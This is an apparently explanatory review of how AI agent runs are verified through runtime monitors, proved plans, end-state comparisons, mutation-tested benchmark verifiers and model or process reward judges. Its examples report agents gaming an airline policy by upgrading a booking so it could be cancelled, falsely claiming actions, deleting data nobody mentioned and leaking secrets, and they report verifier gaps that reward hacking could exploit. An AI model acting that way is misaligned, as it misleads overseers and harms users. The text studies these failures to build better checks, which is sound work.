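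A runtime monitor has to evaluate this formula before the run ends. Under a widely used definition by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, the monitor returns "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run would satisfy the formula, "violated" if none would, and "undetermined" otherwise. The first two verdicts are therefore final.

| Events so far | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Look up B | Undetermined |
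| Look up B, confirm B | Satisfied for good |
| Look up B, cancel B | Violated for good |

Some rules can't be given all three verdicts during a run. A second refund permanently violates "at most one refund", but that rule can't be permanently satisfied while the agent can still act. "Every cancellation is eventually followed by a refund" stays undetermined until the run ends, because a refund could always come next. A monitor can block a call that would break the first rule, but it has to check the second rule when the agent stops.

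"Undetermined" is also different from "unknown", the verdict on a condition that the verifier can't observe, because waiting may resolve an undetermined verdict.

A final verdict applies only to the formula being checked. Suppose the passenger confirms and then writes, "Wait, don't cancel anything yet." Her confirmation has already satisfied the rule permanently, so the monitor would allow the cancellation. The developers would need another rule about withdrawn consent and a way to recognise her second message as a withdrawal.

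### Blocking single actions

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing runtime rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. For the airline, the trigger could be "the agent is about to call the cancellation tool", the condition could be "the record contains no confirmation for this booking", and the enforcement could be "stop and ask the passenger".

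According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and all hazardous actions in tests with embodied agents. Evaluating a rule took milliseconds. These results apply to the hazards that the rules described.

In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) used AgentSpec as a baseline for their own system and translated their rules into AgentSpec's format. On airline tasks, 62% to 86% of the runs under AgentSpec had no violations, depending on the model. They wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so an experienced AgentSpec user might get better results.

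Blocking an action also leaves the task unfinished unless the agent finds an acceptable way to continue. Another system, Agent-C, therefore makes the model generate a compliant call to replace the blocked one.

### Proving a plan before it runs

Soteria tries to avoid such dead ends by checking a whole plan before the agent calls any tool. Its rules are formulas about the log of tool calls. The airline policy in one of its benchmarks forbids cancelling a booking once the passenger has flown any part of it, and the corresponding rule is, in slightly simplified form,

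∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true.

Every call that cancels a booking must come after a call that checked the same booking and found that none of its flights had been flown.

The agent writes its plan as a small program with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse". He and colleagues translate this program into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. The translation adds a log of tool calls and asserts every rule at every point where the plan can end. If some path cancels without checking for flown flights, the log for that path contains no such check, so Dafny rejects the plan. The verifier also checks for branches that can never run and points where the plan could get stuck. After a rejection, the agent receives the error and can revise its plan up to eight times.

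A proof of this kind covers every branch of the plan, including those no test has reached. But the agent may still depart from the plan, so a monitor checks each call against the same rules before the call runs.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. These came from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tool calls. With Claude Opus 4.6 the results were:

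| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run under Soteria broke a rule with any of the four models tested, while the best baseline reached 93% conformance. This result follows largely from the design, because the monitor blocks any call that would break one of the 98 rules, and the conformance score counts violations of those same rules. A working monitor would score 100% no matter what the rules left out. He and colleagues drafted the rules with a language model and checked them against the policy clause by clause, but they still had to correct some rules and add others while auditing the results.

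Most of Soteria's improvement in conformance came from its monitor. On the airline tasks, proving the plans raised the share of runs without a violation from 74% to 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 54% to 56% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor then raised both to 100%.

The completion rates are more informative, because the benchmarks' own evaluators determine whether a task is complete. On the airline tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 88% without a violation under Soteria and 56% under the best baseline. Soteria's advantage was much smaller in a test that repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed only three plan revisions. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

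On Toolathlon, by contrast, Opus completed more tasks without a guardrail than under Soteria, but most of the runs it completed without one broke a rule. Many of the violations on this benchmark were lapses in good working habits, such as not reading a file back after writing it. The person who wanted the file might not mind that lapse if the file is correct.

Soteria's proofs also assume that its descriptions of the tools are accurate. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its description, the system stops the run. A timeout is harder to handle because it returns no result. He and colleagues describe the monitor as logging a call once the tool has returned something. If the airline's refund went through but the reply was lost, the refund might be missing from the log, and a rule allowing only one refund would then let the agent send another.

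### Checking while the model reasons

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) applies rules even earlier, while the model is still working towards an answer or an action. Before deployment, a language model turns a policy document into small checking programs. One retail policy, for example, requires the refund for a cancelled order to go back to the original payment source. The checker for this rule takes the order number, the original source and the proposed target, and returns "false" if source and target differ.

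During a run, a language model extracts the values that the checkers need from the trace so far. If a value is missing, the checker returns "unknown" and the run continues. If a checker returns "false", the system discards what the model has written since that point, inserts an explanation of the problem and lets the model continue. After five unsuccessful corrections, the system returns no solution. Most checks run in parallel with the model, so a correct trace takes no longer than usual, but calls that write data wait for the checker's result.

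Checking partway through helped on puzzles with well-defined intermediate states. With the same checkers and four attempts in each case, the model solved 97.9% of mazes when interwhen checked its reasoning along the way, and 88.8% when the checkers ran only on finished answers. On the customer-service tasks, the checkers worked from tool calls and their results, which are already structured, so those tasks provide little evidence about checking free-form reasoning.

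They do say a lot about incomplete rules. On 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, Bhat and colleagues added rules from different sources to Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model:

| Rules in use | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the policy document | 42.1% |
| Also rules found by examining runs | 71.1% |
| Also checks that a small model derived from the request | 87.7% |

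The policy document alone added 10 points, and the rules Bhat and colleagues found by examining a few runs added 29 more. In one case, the policy allowed "at most 2GB" of extra data where the task required exactly 2GB, so even a perfect formal version of the policy would have accepted 1GB. The extra rules came from runs on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. But developers of a real service could also learn from their own failed runs, and would probably have to.

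For interwhen's guarantee, Bhat and colleagues count a trace as compliant if no rule ever returns "false" on it. If a checker never receives the values it needs, its rule stays "unknown" to the end and doesn't stop the answer.

### What a translation can lose

All these methods require a person or a model to translate ordinary language into a formal one. The main objection to formal rules is that the gap between the written conditions and the real ones then arises earlier, during translation, where it may be harder to see. A program can prove that a plan satisfies a formula without being able to prove that the formula expresses what the airline meant.

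Small translation errors can change what a rule permits. If a translator drops "c′.booking = c.booking" from the rule about flown flights, a check on booking B permits the agent to cancel A. If the translator drops "c′ ≺ c", the agent can cancel first and check afterwards. Both faulty formulas are well formed and would look reasonable to someone reading quickly.

On the Planetarium benchmark, models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, and a program tests whether the result is equivalent to the correct version. Dantas and colleagues report that 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were syntactically valid but only 24.8% were semantically correct, so about three in four of the valid files described the wrong problem. A planner or validator could process most of those files without raising an error. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2% semantic correctness.

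GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. More recently, Bhat and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 use the proof language Lean to write a formal specification of the telecom policy, checkers for it, and proofs that the checkers match the specification. The agent scored 83.8% with these checkers, close to the 87.7% it reached with checkers that people had validated by hand. This shows that a recent model can translate an explicit policy well enough to be useful on that benchmark. The evidence is indirect, because the scores don't measure how many of the individual translations were correct. The Lean proofs also can't establish that the specification matches the policy, so a person still has to check that.

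Another approach is to give the language model less to translate. Shrestha and colleagues compile the catalogue of tools into PDDL with an ordinary program. The language model only has to state which results the user wants, and a classical planner works out the steps. Across four benchmarks, their system beat a standard tool-calling agent by up to 28.9 percentage points. However, the planner's model records only that a value such as a booking number is available, not which booking it belongs to, so cancelling booking A and cancelling booking B would be the same abstract plan. A language model checks whether a call concerned the right item, but only after the call, which is too late to prevent a wrong cancellation.

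### Proofs of too little

A correct proof can establish almost nothing if the rule is weak. Suppose a function should return the position of the first element equal to x in a list of n elements, or −1 if there is none. A model might write the contract "the result lies between −1 and n − 1". A verifier will prove that a function that always returns −1 satisfies this contract.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, describe a system that generates C programs together with formal contracts. An automatic verifier then tries to prove that each program meets its contract. Of 298 programs with complete proofs, their check against the original requirement rejected 51. In 17 of those cases, the contract contained only general properties, such as memory safety or the range of the result, and nothing specific to the task. The other 34 contracts contradicted the requirement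 or couldn't be matched to it reliably.

These were short functions, and the system gave the model detailed guidance on writing provable contracts. When Wang, Sun and colleagues replaced that guidance with generic instructions, 51 of 183 proved programs (28%) had contracts with nothing specific to the task, up from 6%. Their acceptance standard is also fairly low, because a contract can pass even if it covers only one branch of the requirement.

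Rules for agents can be too weak in a similar way. He and colleagues describe an airline run in which an agent with no guardrail upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. The benchmark gave the agent full credit. Soteria's eligibility rule allows a cancellation if an earlier lookup shows a business-class booking. The agent's only lookups came before the upgrade, so this run would fail the rule. If the agent had looked up the booking again after the upgrade, that rule on its own would have accepted the cancellation, even though the policy doesn't permit upgrading a booking in order to cancel it.

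### Finding the gaps before they matter

People who favour formal rules can reply that translation errors, unlike unwritten expectations, can be inspected. A formula is short, and a person can check it once and then use it for thousands of runs. Several methods make this check easier.

A translation tool can ask the user about ambiguous requirements. Dantas and colleagues describe NL2Spec, which queries the user when a requirement has more than one reading, and ClarifySTL, which uses a clarification dialogue for rules about timing. These questions reduce errors, but none of the reviewed studies showed a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains.

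A second method checks for incomplete contracts. Wang, Sun and colleagues first run a simple program that rejects any contract with no clause about the task's actual result. A language model then divides the requirement into clauses and marks each as covered, missing, contradictory or ambiguous, alongside the matching part of the contract. An expert who labelled all 298 proved programs without seeing the checker's output agreed with its decision to accept or reject in 290 cases. The checker's errors included accepting four contracts that contradicted the requirement, so it is useful as a filter but can't replace the expert where a mistake would have serious consequences.

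The clause-by-clause record is useful even when the contract passes, because it can show which requirements the proof doesn't cover. The airline's developers could attach a similar record to every verdict:

| Condition | Coverage |
|---|---|
| A booking for the flight is cancelled and refunded | Checked |
| One refund only | Checked, except for calls that time out |
| Other bookings unchanged | Checked if the description of "cancel" includes linked flights |
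| Confirmation before cancellation | Order checked; a model decides whether the passenger's message is a yes |
| The right booking cancelled | Not covered |

Unlike the word "verified", this record would show that an accepted plan still needs someone to confirm which booking the passenger wants to keep. The record can list conditions that appear in the request or the policy but that no rule covers, but it will omit any condition that nobody has thought of.

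### How good the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence behind nine principal claims in this field on GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High through Moderate and Low to Very Low. They rated two claims Moderate and seven Very Low, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Dantas and colleagues also judged 12 of the 38 studies at high risk of bias and only six at low risk.

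The GRADE assessment may be somewhat harsh here. The review lists the lack of randomised evaluations as a weakness of the field, but randomisation matters less when researchers can run two systems on exactly the same tasks. The narrow range of domains is a more serious weakness, because many of the results above come from a few simulated customer-service benchmarks whose short, explicit policies suit formal rules.

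The review also has weaknesses, which it reports. One reviewer did the original screening. When the team repeated the search in September 2026, the new search returned only 13 of the 38 studies. It also returned ten earlier studies that the first search had missed and that all three screeners would have included.

The low ratings apply to the measured figures, such as how often a translation is correct or how many unsafe actions a monitor stops, not to the logic of plan validation. If the tool descriptions are accurate and the rules are right, a plan that passes does satisfy those rules. It is much less certain how often both conditions hold in ordinary use, particularly for long tasks. Dantas and colleagues say existing verified systems can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, which is shorter than many runs by agents that fix software bugs.

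## Judging the end state

Unlike a plan validator, a verifier that runs after the run is over doesn't need an accurate description of the airline's tools, because it can check whether booking C, the passenger's flight home, is still in the database.

A verifier that judges the end state doesn't need to check how the agent reached it. The agent may look up the bookings in any order, ask the passenger one question or two, and repeat a failed search. A verifier that compared these steps with a single approved sequence would reject many good runs.

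The main argument for judging the end state, though, is that it is hard to fake. An agent can write "I have cancelled booking B" without calling the cancellation tool, and someone reading the conversation would see nothing wrong. The booking table shows a cancellation only if the agent made one. The conversation can also hide harm. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a malicious package, which then secretly sends passwords to an outside server. The run record may contain only an installation command and a success message, while the receiving server's log shows that the passwords arrived.

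### From starting state to comparison

To run a state check, a tester puts the database or repository into a known starting state. The agent then does the task, and a program compares the final state with the starting state. The difference, Δ, is a list of the records that the run added, removed or changed, ignoring fields such as timestamps whose changes don't matter.

Let R be the changes that the task requires and P the further changes that it permits, such as the seat that a cancellation frees. The end state is acceptable if

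R ⊆ Δ ⊆ R ∪ P.

The left half covers the postconditions (everything the task requires must have happened), and the right half covers the frame conditions (nothing else may have happened unless the task permits it). These lists must count repeated entries separately, or two identical refunds would look like one.

Suppose the passenger has said that she wants to keep A and give up B. The bad run from the first section then compares as follows:

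| Record | Before | After the run | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking A | Active | Cancelled | Active |
| Booking B | Active | Active | Cancelled |
| Booking C | Active | Cancelled | Active |
| Refunds | None | Two for A | One for B |

Every row is wrong, so a full comparison would reject the run. The airline's two written conditions require only that one of the two bookings shows as cancelled and has a refund. They are a weak check on the left half of the table and don't cover the right half.

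When the task is to fix a program, the end state is a repository. Many different patches can fix the same fault, so requiring the repository to match one correct version would be too strict. The verifier runs tests in it instead. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests. The first set failed before the fix and must now pass, which shows that the agent solved the problem. The second set passed before the fix and must still pass, which shows that the agent broke nothing those tests cover.

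A benchmark's author can prepare the correct result in advance, but an airline has to work out which changes each passenger's request requires and which it permits.

### Testing a verifier with edited runs

Software testers use mutation testing to find out what a set of tests misses. They put a small fault into a correct program and see whether any test fails. If none does, either the tests have a gap or the change made no difference to what the program does. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applies this method to two agent benchmarks, replacing the program with a correct run and the tests with the benchmark's verifier.

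In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps, such as those for payments and music. In WorkArena, they use a browser to fill in forms and place orders on ServiceNow, a platform for running company services. Abrich took correct runs from both benchmarks, edited them by hand and had each benchmark's own verifier grade the result. Some edits left out work or changed a value, and others added something nobody had asked for. Before grading, a separate check of the stored data established whether the edit had produced a wrong result. As a further control, Abrich gave verifiers the correct run for a task that differed from the assigned one in a single detail, such as the amount or the recipient.

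| Edit | Confirmed false acceptances, AppWorld | Confirmed false acceptances, WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 0 of 168 | 0 of 93 |
| Unrequested change | 6 of 48 | 36 of 36 |
| Run for a task with one different detail | 0 of 43 | 0 of 75 |

WorkArena's verifiers also passed nine runs with a missing field, but in each case the form's default value was already correct. AppWorld's verifiers passed another 33 runs that repeated a write (an action that changes stored data). The repeats did not increase the app's count of changes, so Abrich treats those passes as unconfirmed.

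The six false acceptances in AppWorld came from two templates, each of which generates three tasks that differ only in details. In one template, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. The edited run sends the last one again, so one coworker receives two requests for the same money. AppWorld's tests match each new request to an expected share by its recipient, so the two requests become one entry, and no test counts the requests. In the other template, the edited run adds the same song to a queue twice.

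Adding one assertion per template fixed the problem. For the dinner, the assertion requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. Abrich also applied them to 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed, and all 13 passed again. In one of these, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which neither version of the tests checks for.

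WorkArena already had a script in the web page that sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag is usually lost with the old one. A verifier that ran only once, after submission, passed all 36 valid runs in which an extra field was changed.

The software that runs WorkArena can also call the verifier after every step. In a second experiment with the same 12 fields, checking after every step caught every extra field filled in first and every drop-down menu filled in last, but missed all eight text and reference fields filled in last. The browser reports a change to such a field only when the cursor leaves it, which here probably happened on the click that submitted the form. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the verifier rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

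Abrich warns that these counts don't estimate how common the errors are. The edits came from someone who had read the verifiers' code and knew where to look for faults. Tasks from the same template almost always received the same verdict, so the six duplicates amount to two faults, and the 36 WorkArena runs cover 12 fields on two kinds of form. Another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result. Abrich heads a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions, although the code and evidence are public.

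The duplicates also matter for training, because reinforcement learning often rewards a model based on the score from a benchmark's verifier. Abrich names three published methods, CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit, that compute their rewards from AppWorld's test results and report training on 90 tasks. The released training set has 90 tasks, including the three dinner tasks. A run with the duplicate request would earn the same maximum reward as the correct one, so the reward would neither encourage duplicates nor correct them.

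Abrich did not train a model, so it is unknown whether this changes an agent's behaviour. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request sent the same call twice. All 29 failed, some of them on a test that counts requests, so none of these runs passed despite the repeated call.

### Omissions that do get through

On other benchmarks, verifiers don't reliably catch missing work, so they need help with more than frame conditions. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered the reference solutions of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, for instance by removing one step or changing one value to a neighbouring one. On 89 tasks, the official verifier handled every altered solution correctly. On 33, it accepted at least one wrong solution and caught only 53% of the wrong solutions on average.

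On the remaining 24 tasks, the correct result was to leave the database unchanged, for example because the policy forbade what the customer wanted. The database ends up the same whether an agent refuses properly or never replies, so an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. On 23 of those tasks no other check applied, so it received full marks.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose hand-written verifiers they considered the strongest of those they examined. On 36 of 106 tasks, the verifier gave full marks to the reference patch even with a block of its changes removed.

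### Adding checks for what should survive

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) show in *OSGuard* how adding frame conditions affects a benchmark's scores. They built 45 new versions of 40 tasks from OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer. Each version kept the original instructions but added something to the environment that the agent ought to preserve.

In one task, the agent must clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history. In the new version, the history also contains visits to other sites. Deleting everything is quicker and satisfies the request, but it destroys entries the user never mentioned. The new evaluator keeps the original test of success and adds checks on the final state, such as whether files, permissions and settings are intact.

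The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed the original test in all 45 tasks. It did so safely in 28 (62.2%) and broke at least one added condition in the other 17. It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something.

These figures show how much a score can depend on conditions that nobody had reason to write for the original tasks, which lacked the extra files and history entries. They don't measure the rate of damage in everyday use, because Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan deliberately made the unsafe shortcut tempting and tested only one agent, from 2025.

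A second model also reviewed each action before it ran. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15, and safe ones stayed at 28. The state checks exposed failures that this reviewer mostly let through, but only after the agent had caused them. That does no harm in testing, because the tester can reset the computer, but in live use the check has to happen before the changes become permanent. Abrich mentions a system, EffectMatch, that compares changes with an approved outcome and blocks those that don't match.

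### Tests that reject correct work

Stricter checks on the end state can also reject good runs. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many tests in the original SWE-bench were too specific, and some were unrelated to the bug the agent was supposed to fix. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in the new benchmark came from those that passed the screening.

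Many unfair tests survived as well. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions. That proportion doesn't apply to the other tasks, because unfair tests are most common among tasks that models fail. But even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, have unfair tests. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests may explain many of the models' apparent failures.

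OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some of these tasks are too strict and others are vague or misleading, so not all of them have unfair tests. A separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. Some tests require solutions to use the class names that the original programmer happened to choose.

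A class name is part of the end state, but the person who reported the bug probably didn't care about it. Tests written around one accepted solution can easily turn its accidental details into requirements. Similarly, comparing the result with a single goal database might reject a good run because the agent added a helpful note to a passenger's file.

Zhang and colleagues found that official verifiers accept wrong work more often than they reject correct work. Much of the difference between this result and the audits above comes from the samples. OpenAI looked at tasks that models had failed, where false rejections turn up. Zhang and colleagues mostly took solutions that the verifier had accepted and damaged them, which tends to reveal false acceptances. Neither sample shows which error is more common across all runs. Developers who want to find both kinds have to examine passes as well as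 failures.

### Writing the verifier before any attempt

All of these verifiers took people a lot of work, and most real tasks don't have one. One shortcut is to have a coding agent write the verifier. Zhang and colleagues tried this with seven existing harnesses, and built their own system, Veritas, to correct the mistakes they expected. Each harness gets the task and the starting state, but no reference solution and no attempt to judge, because no agent has tried the task yet.

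Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent, OpenCode.

The first addition is a list of the evidence available to the verifier when it judges a run. On τ²-bench, that is the conversation and the database before and after the run. Every check must rest on something in the list, and the conversation can't override the database on any point the database can settle. In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity. In one attempt, the customer gave her date of birth, but the database held no record of a verification. Plain OpenCode's verifier accepted the attempt because the date of birth appeared in the conversation. The verifier from Veritas looked for the database record and rejected it.

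Veritas also has a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airlines to cover requirements that a task leaves unstated. The agent writing the verifier searches the library and uses only the rules that fit. In one airline task, a passenger with silver membership wanted her full free baggage allowance on a basic-economy ticket. Without the library, Claude Code looked through existing basic-economy bookings, found none with a bag, and wrote a verifier that required zero bags. With Veritas's additions, it found a rule about silver members in ordinary economy and correctly inferred that she was entitled to one bag. The agents writing these verifiers did not see an airline manual, but a real airline could supply its own.

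The remaining addition is a set of nine principles for writing the verifier. For example, the verifier must fail an attempt that does nothing, and each comparison should be as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. On τ²-bench, removing the principles hurt results more than removing either the evidence list or the rules, because the agent then wrote more checks and rejected more correct runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the evidence list mattered most, because about three times as many attempts received no verdict without it.

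Zhang and colleagues measured how often the verdicts matched those of the official verifiers, after removing official verdicts that they had found to be wrong. They used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. They counted a missing verdict as a wrong one. With the same model, GLM-5.2, in every harness, the results were:

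| Benchmark | Veritas | Best plain harness |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |

If a third of the official verdicts and a third of the generated ones were passes, the two figures for τ²-bench would mean agreement on about 91% and 88% of attempts, a difference of four or five attempts out of 166. Veritas's lead over plain Claude Code, the best plain harness on that benchmark, was smaller than the 0.083 difference between two runs of Claude Code. The team had also developed Veritas on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks. It added the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and the scientific tasks of TB-Science only after finalizing the design, so those results are the fairer test. Veritas led there as well, but with GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's own harness did better on both.

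The errors were also lopsided, which the Terminal-Bench score of 0.47 doesn't show. On 97% of tasks, the verifiers from Veritas rejected attempts that did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. At that rate, using them to screen an agent's work would discard more than half of the correct solutions.

Under Veritas's rule for incomplete specifications, if none of the evidence can show whether a requirement holds, the agent should declare it unchecked and not invent a test for it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the goal was to predict certain positions in protein sequences. Two other harnesses built their verifiers around a guessed answer, and those verifiers rejected the correct solution. Veritas's verifiers tested the format and whether each predicted position held the right kind of amino acid, and they accepted the solution.

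The rule's drawback is that those verifiers would also accept a wrong prediction in the right format. The verdict also doesn't show what went unchecked. On τ²-bench, the verifier must return true or false, so a run can pass even if an important requirement was never examined. An earlier version of the system made the agent state which evidence each check used and which requirements no evidence could settle. The team stopped enforcing this because it didn't improve agreement with the official verdicts. But that measure could hardly capture the benefit of these statements, since the official verdicts are also only pass or fail. Developers who want to know which requirements went unchecked would have to ask for that list separately.

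### Conditions about the path

The usual objection to judging the end state is that some conditions apply to the steps taken to reach it. For example, an agent must get confirmation before cancelling a booking, and must not read a passenger's address out to a stranger. An agent can break either rule and still get a perfect score for the outcome, because the final bookings are the same.

Recording more than the final state solves part of the problem. The detectors in V³AST-Bench also read event logs, so they can confirm that a secret reached an outside server even if the agent's machine shows no sign of it. Feng and colleagues pair each risky task with a harmless version, because an agent can avoid leaks by doing nothing. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless versions but caused verified harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted towards its score.

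The airline could likewise store each confirmation with the time it arrived. A confirmation that the passenger gives by pressing a button is better evidence than one that the agent enters for her. In the banking task, the agent itself called the tool that logged the identity check, so it could have left the same record without asking the customer anything.

The other reply is to match the type of check to the task. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobilePA-Bench*, do this for 1,705 tasks on a simulated phone. Before testing any model, they gave each task one of three main checks:

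- a tool-call check, where particular calls, their details or their order matter;
- a state check, where several routes to the same result are valid;
- a behaviour check, where the agent should do something like ask for clarification or hand the task to another agent.

Model judges apply a rubric for the behaviour checks, and two of them have to agree before a run passes. Some tasks also have gates, which are extra conditions on the run. For example, the agent may have to look up the user's stored preferences, or load a written procedure before using any other tool. A run succeeds only if it passes the main check and every gate.

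Separating these results shows where a run failed. On tasks that required a written procedure, Gemini 3.6 Flash loaded a suitable one 98.5% of the time, but both loaded one and completed the task only 68.5% of the time. Checking only whether it loaded the procedure would have missed those failures. On memory tasks, Qwen 3.8 Max failed the gate in 66 of 376 cases and passed it but failed the task in another 35. The gates can show that the agent retrieved the right information but, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, not that it used that information.

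Each condition in the duplicate booking example would need a different check. The payment records can show whether there was one refund, and comparing the booking table can show whether C is still there. The order of messages and tool calls can show whether the passenger replied before the cancellation. If her reply was "fine, I suppose", a person or a model still has to decide whether she agreed.

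## Judging the steps with a model

A language model can read every run and judge whether a reply such as "fine, I suppose" amounts to consent. People who favour model judges also expect a capable one to catch mistakes that no rule covers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to compare two shops' shipping options for a car part but also put the part in its shopping cart. The rubric for the task had no criterion about the cart, but the model judge noticed the unrequested item in the run record.

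A reader can also locate a mistake, which helps a developer who has to fix the agent. Comparing databases would show only that the passenger's bookings A and C are gone and that she has two refunds. The run record shows that the agent chose A without asking her and resent the refund request after a timeout.

Models sometimes do tedious, careful reading better than people. In another of the runs that Rosset and colleagues collected, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly and then picked the wrong car. A human annotator at first gave it credit because the search looked methodical. The model judge identified a cheaper car in the filtered results.

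### Scores for single steps

Much of the early work on judging steps concerned mathematics, where a solution is a list of short deductions. A process reward model is a model that developers train to score each of them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the score of step i as

rᵢ = R(p, τ₁ … τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ),

where p is the problem, τᵢ is the step and τ₁ … τᵢ₋₁ are the steps before it. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution.

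At first, people wrote the training labels. Lightman and colleagues published the best-known set, PRM800K, in 2023. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 800,000 human labels to cover just 12,000 problems.

Later methods, such as Math-Shepherd from 2024, replaced the annotators with sampling. A model starts from the step in question and writes K different continuations, and the step's label is the share that reach the known answer:

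vᵢ = (continuations from step i that reach the known answer) / K.

Suppose that six of eight continuations from step 3 reach the answer but only one of eight from step 4 does. The labels are 0.75 and 0.125, and the solution probably went wrong at step 4. Liu and colleagues point out that these labels measure a step's value, meaning its expected contribution to the final answer, which can differ from its correctness. A wrong step gets a high label if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step on a very hard problem gets a low one.

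To produce such labels for its agent, an airline would need to restore the database to its state before each step and run the agent many times from there, which is feasible in a simulator. Getting a known answer is harder, because the airline has only its two written conditions, and either booking can satisfy them. If the agent cancels A without asking, all eight continuations may well refund A, so the wrong cancellation gets a label of 1.0. If the agent asks the passenger which booking she wants to keep, and she doesn't answer in one of the eight continuations, the question gets 0.875. Labels computed from a partial specification can therefore teach a model to prefer the worse step.

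### Step labels without a reference answer

Rahman and colleagues tried to label steps without using the known answer. A model checked each mathematical solution 16 times, marking every step correct or incorrect, and each step received the majority label. They trained a process reward model on these labels and tested it on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which a verifier must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on flawed ones.

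| Source of the training labels | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 |
| One check, with the known answer supplied | 66.4 |
| Majority of 16 checks on each step | 67.5 |

The lead over the method that used the known answer is small, at 1.1 points. The explanation is that a verifier that knows the final answer tends to mark flawed steps as correct when the solution reaches the right answer, and sound steps as incorrect when it doesn't. Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote agreed with their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check agreed on 76%.

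Voting removes mistakes that vary from one check to the next, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. It also can't supply a fact that is missing from what the model reads. The text of a solution contains everything needed to check whether an algebraic step follows from the previous one. But if nobody has asked the airline passenger which booking she wants to keep, the model can't find out by reading the airline's run record sixteen times.

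Another approach checks the claims inside a trace by program. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to choose chess moves. They first taught each model to write its analysis in a fixed format, listing candidate moves, what each one captures and the resulting chance of winning. A short program could then extract every claim and compare it with the rules of chess or with the verdict of a chess engine. The results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, were:

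| Training | Best move found | Average error in claimed chance of winning | Chosen move is the one its own analysis rates highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the format only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Then rewards for the right move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Then rewards for the right move and for true claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |

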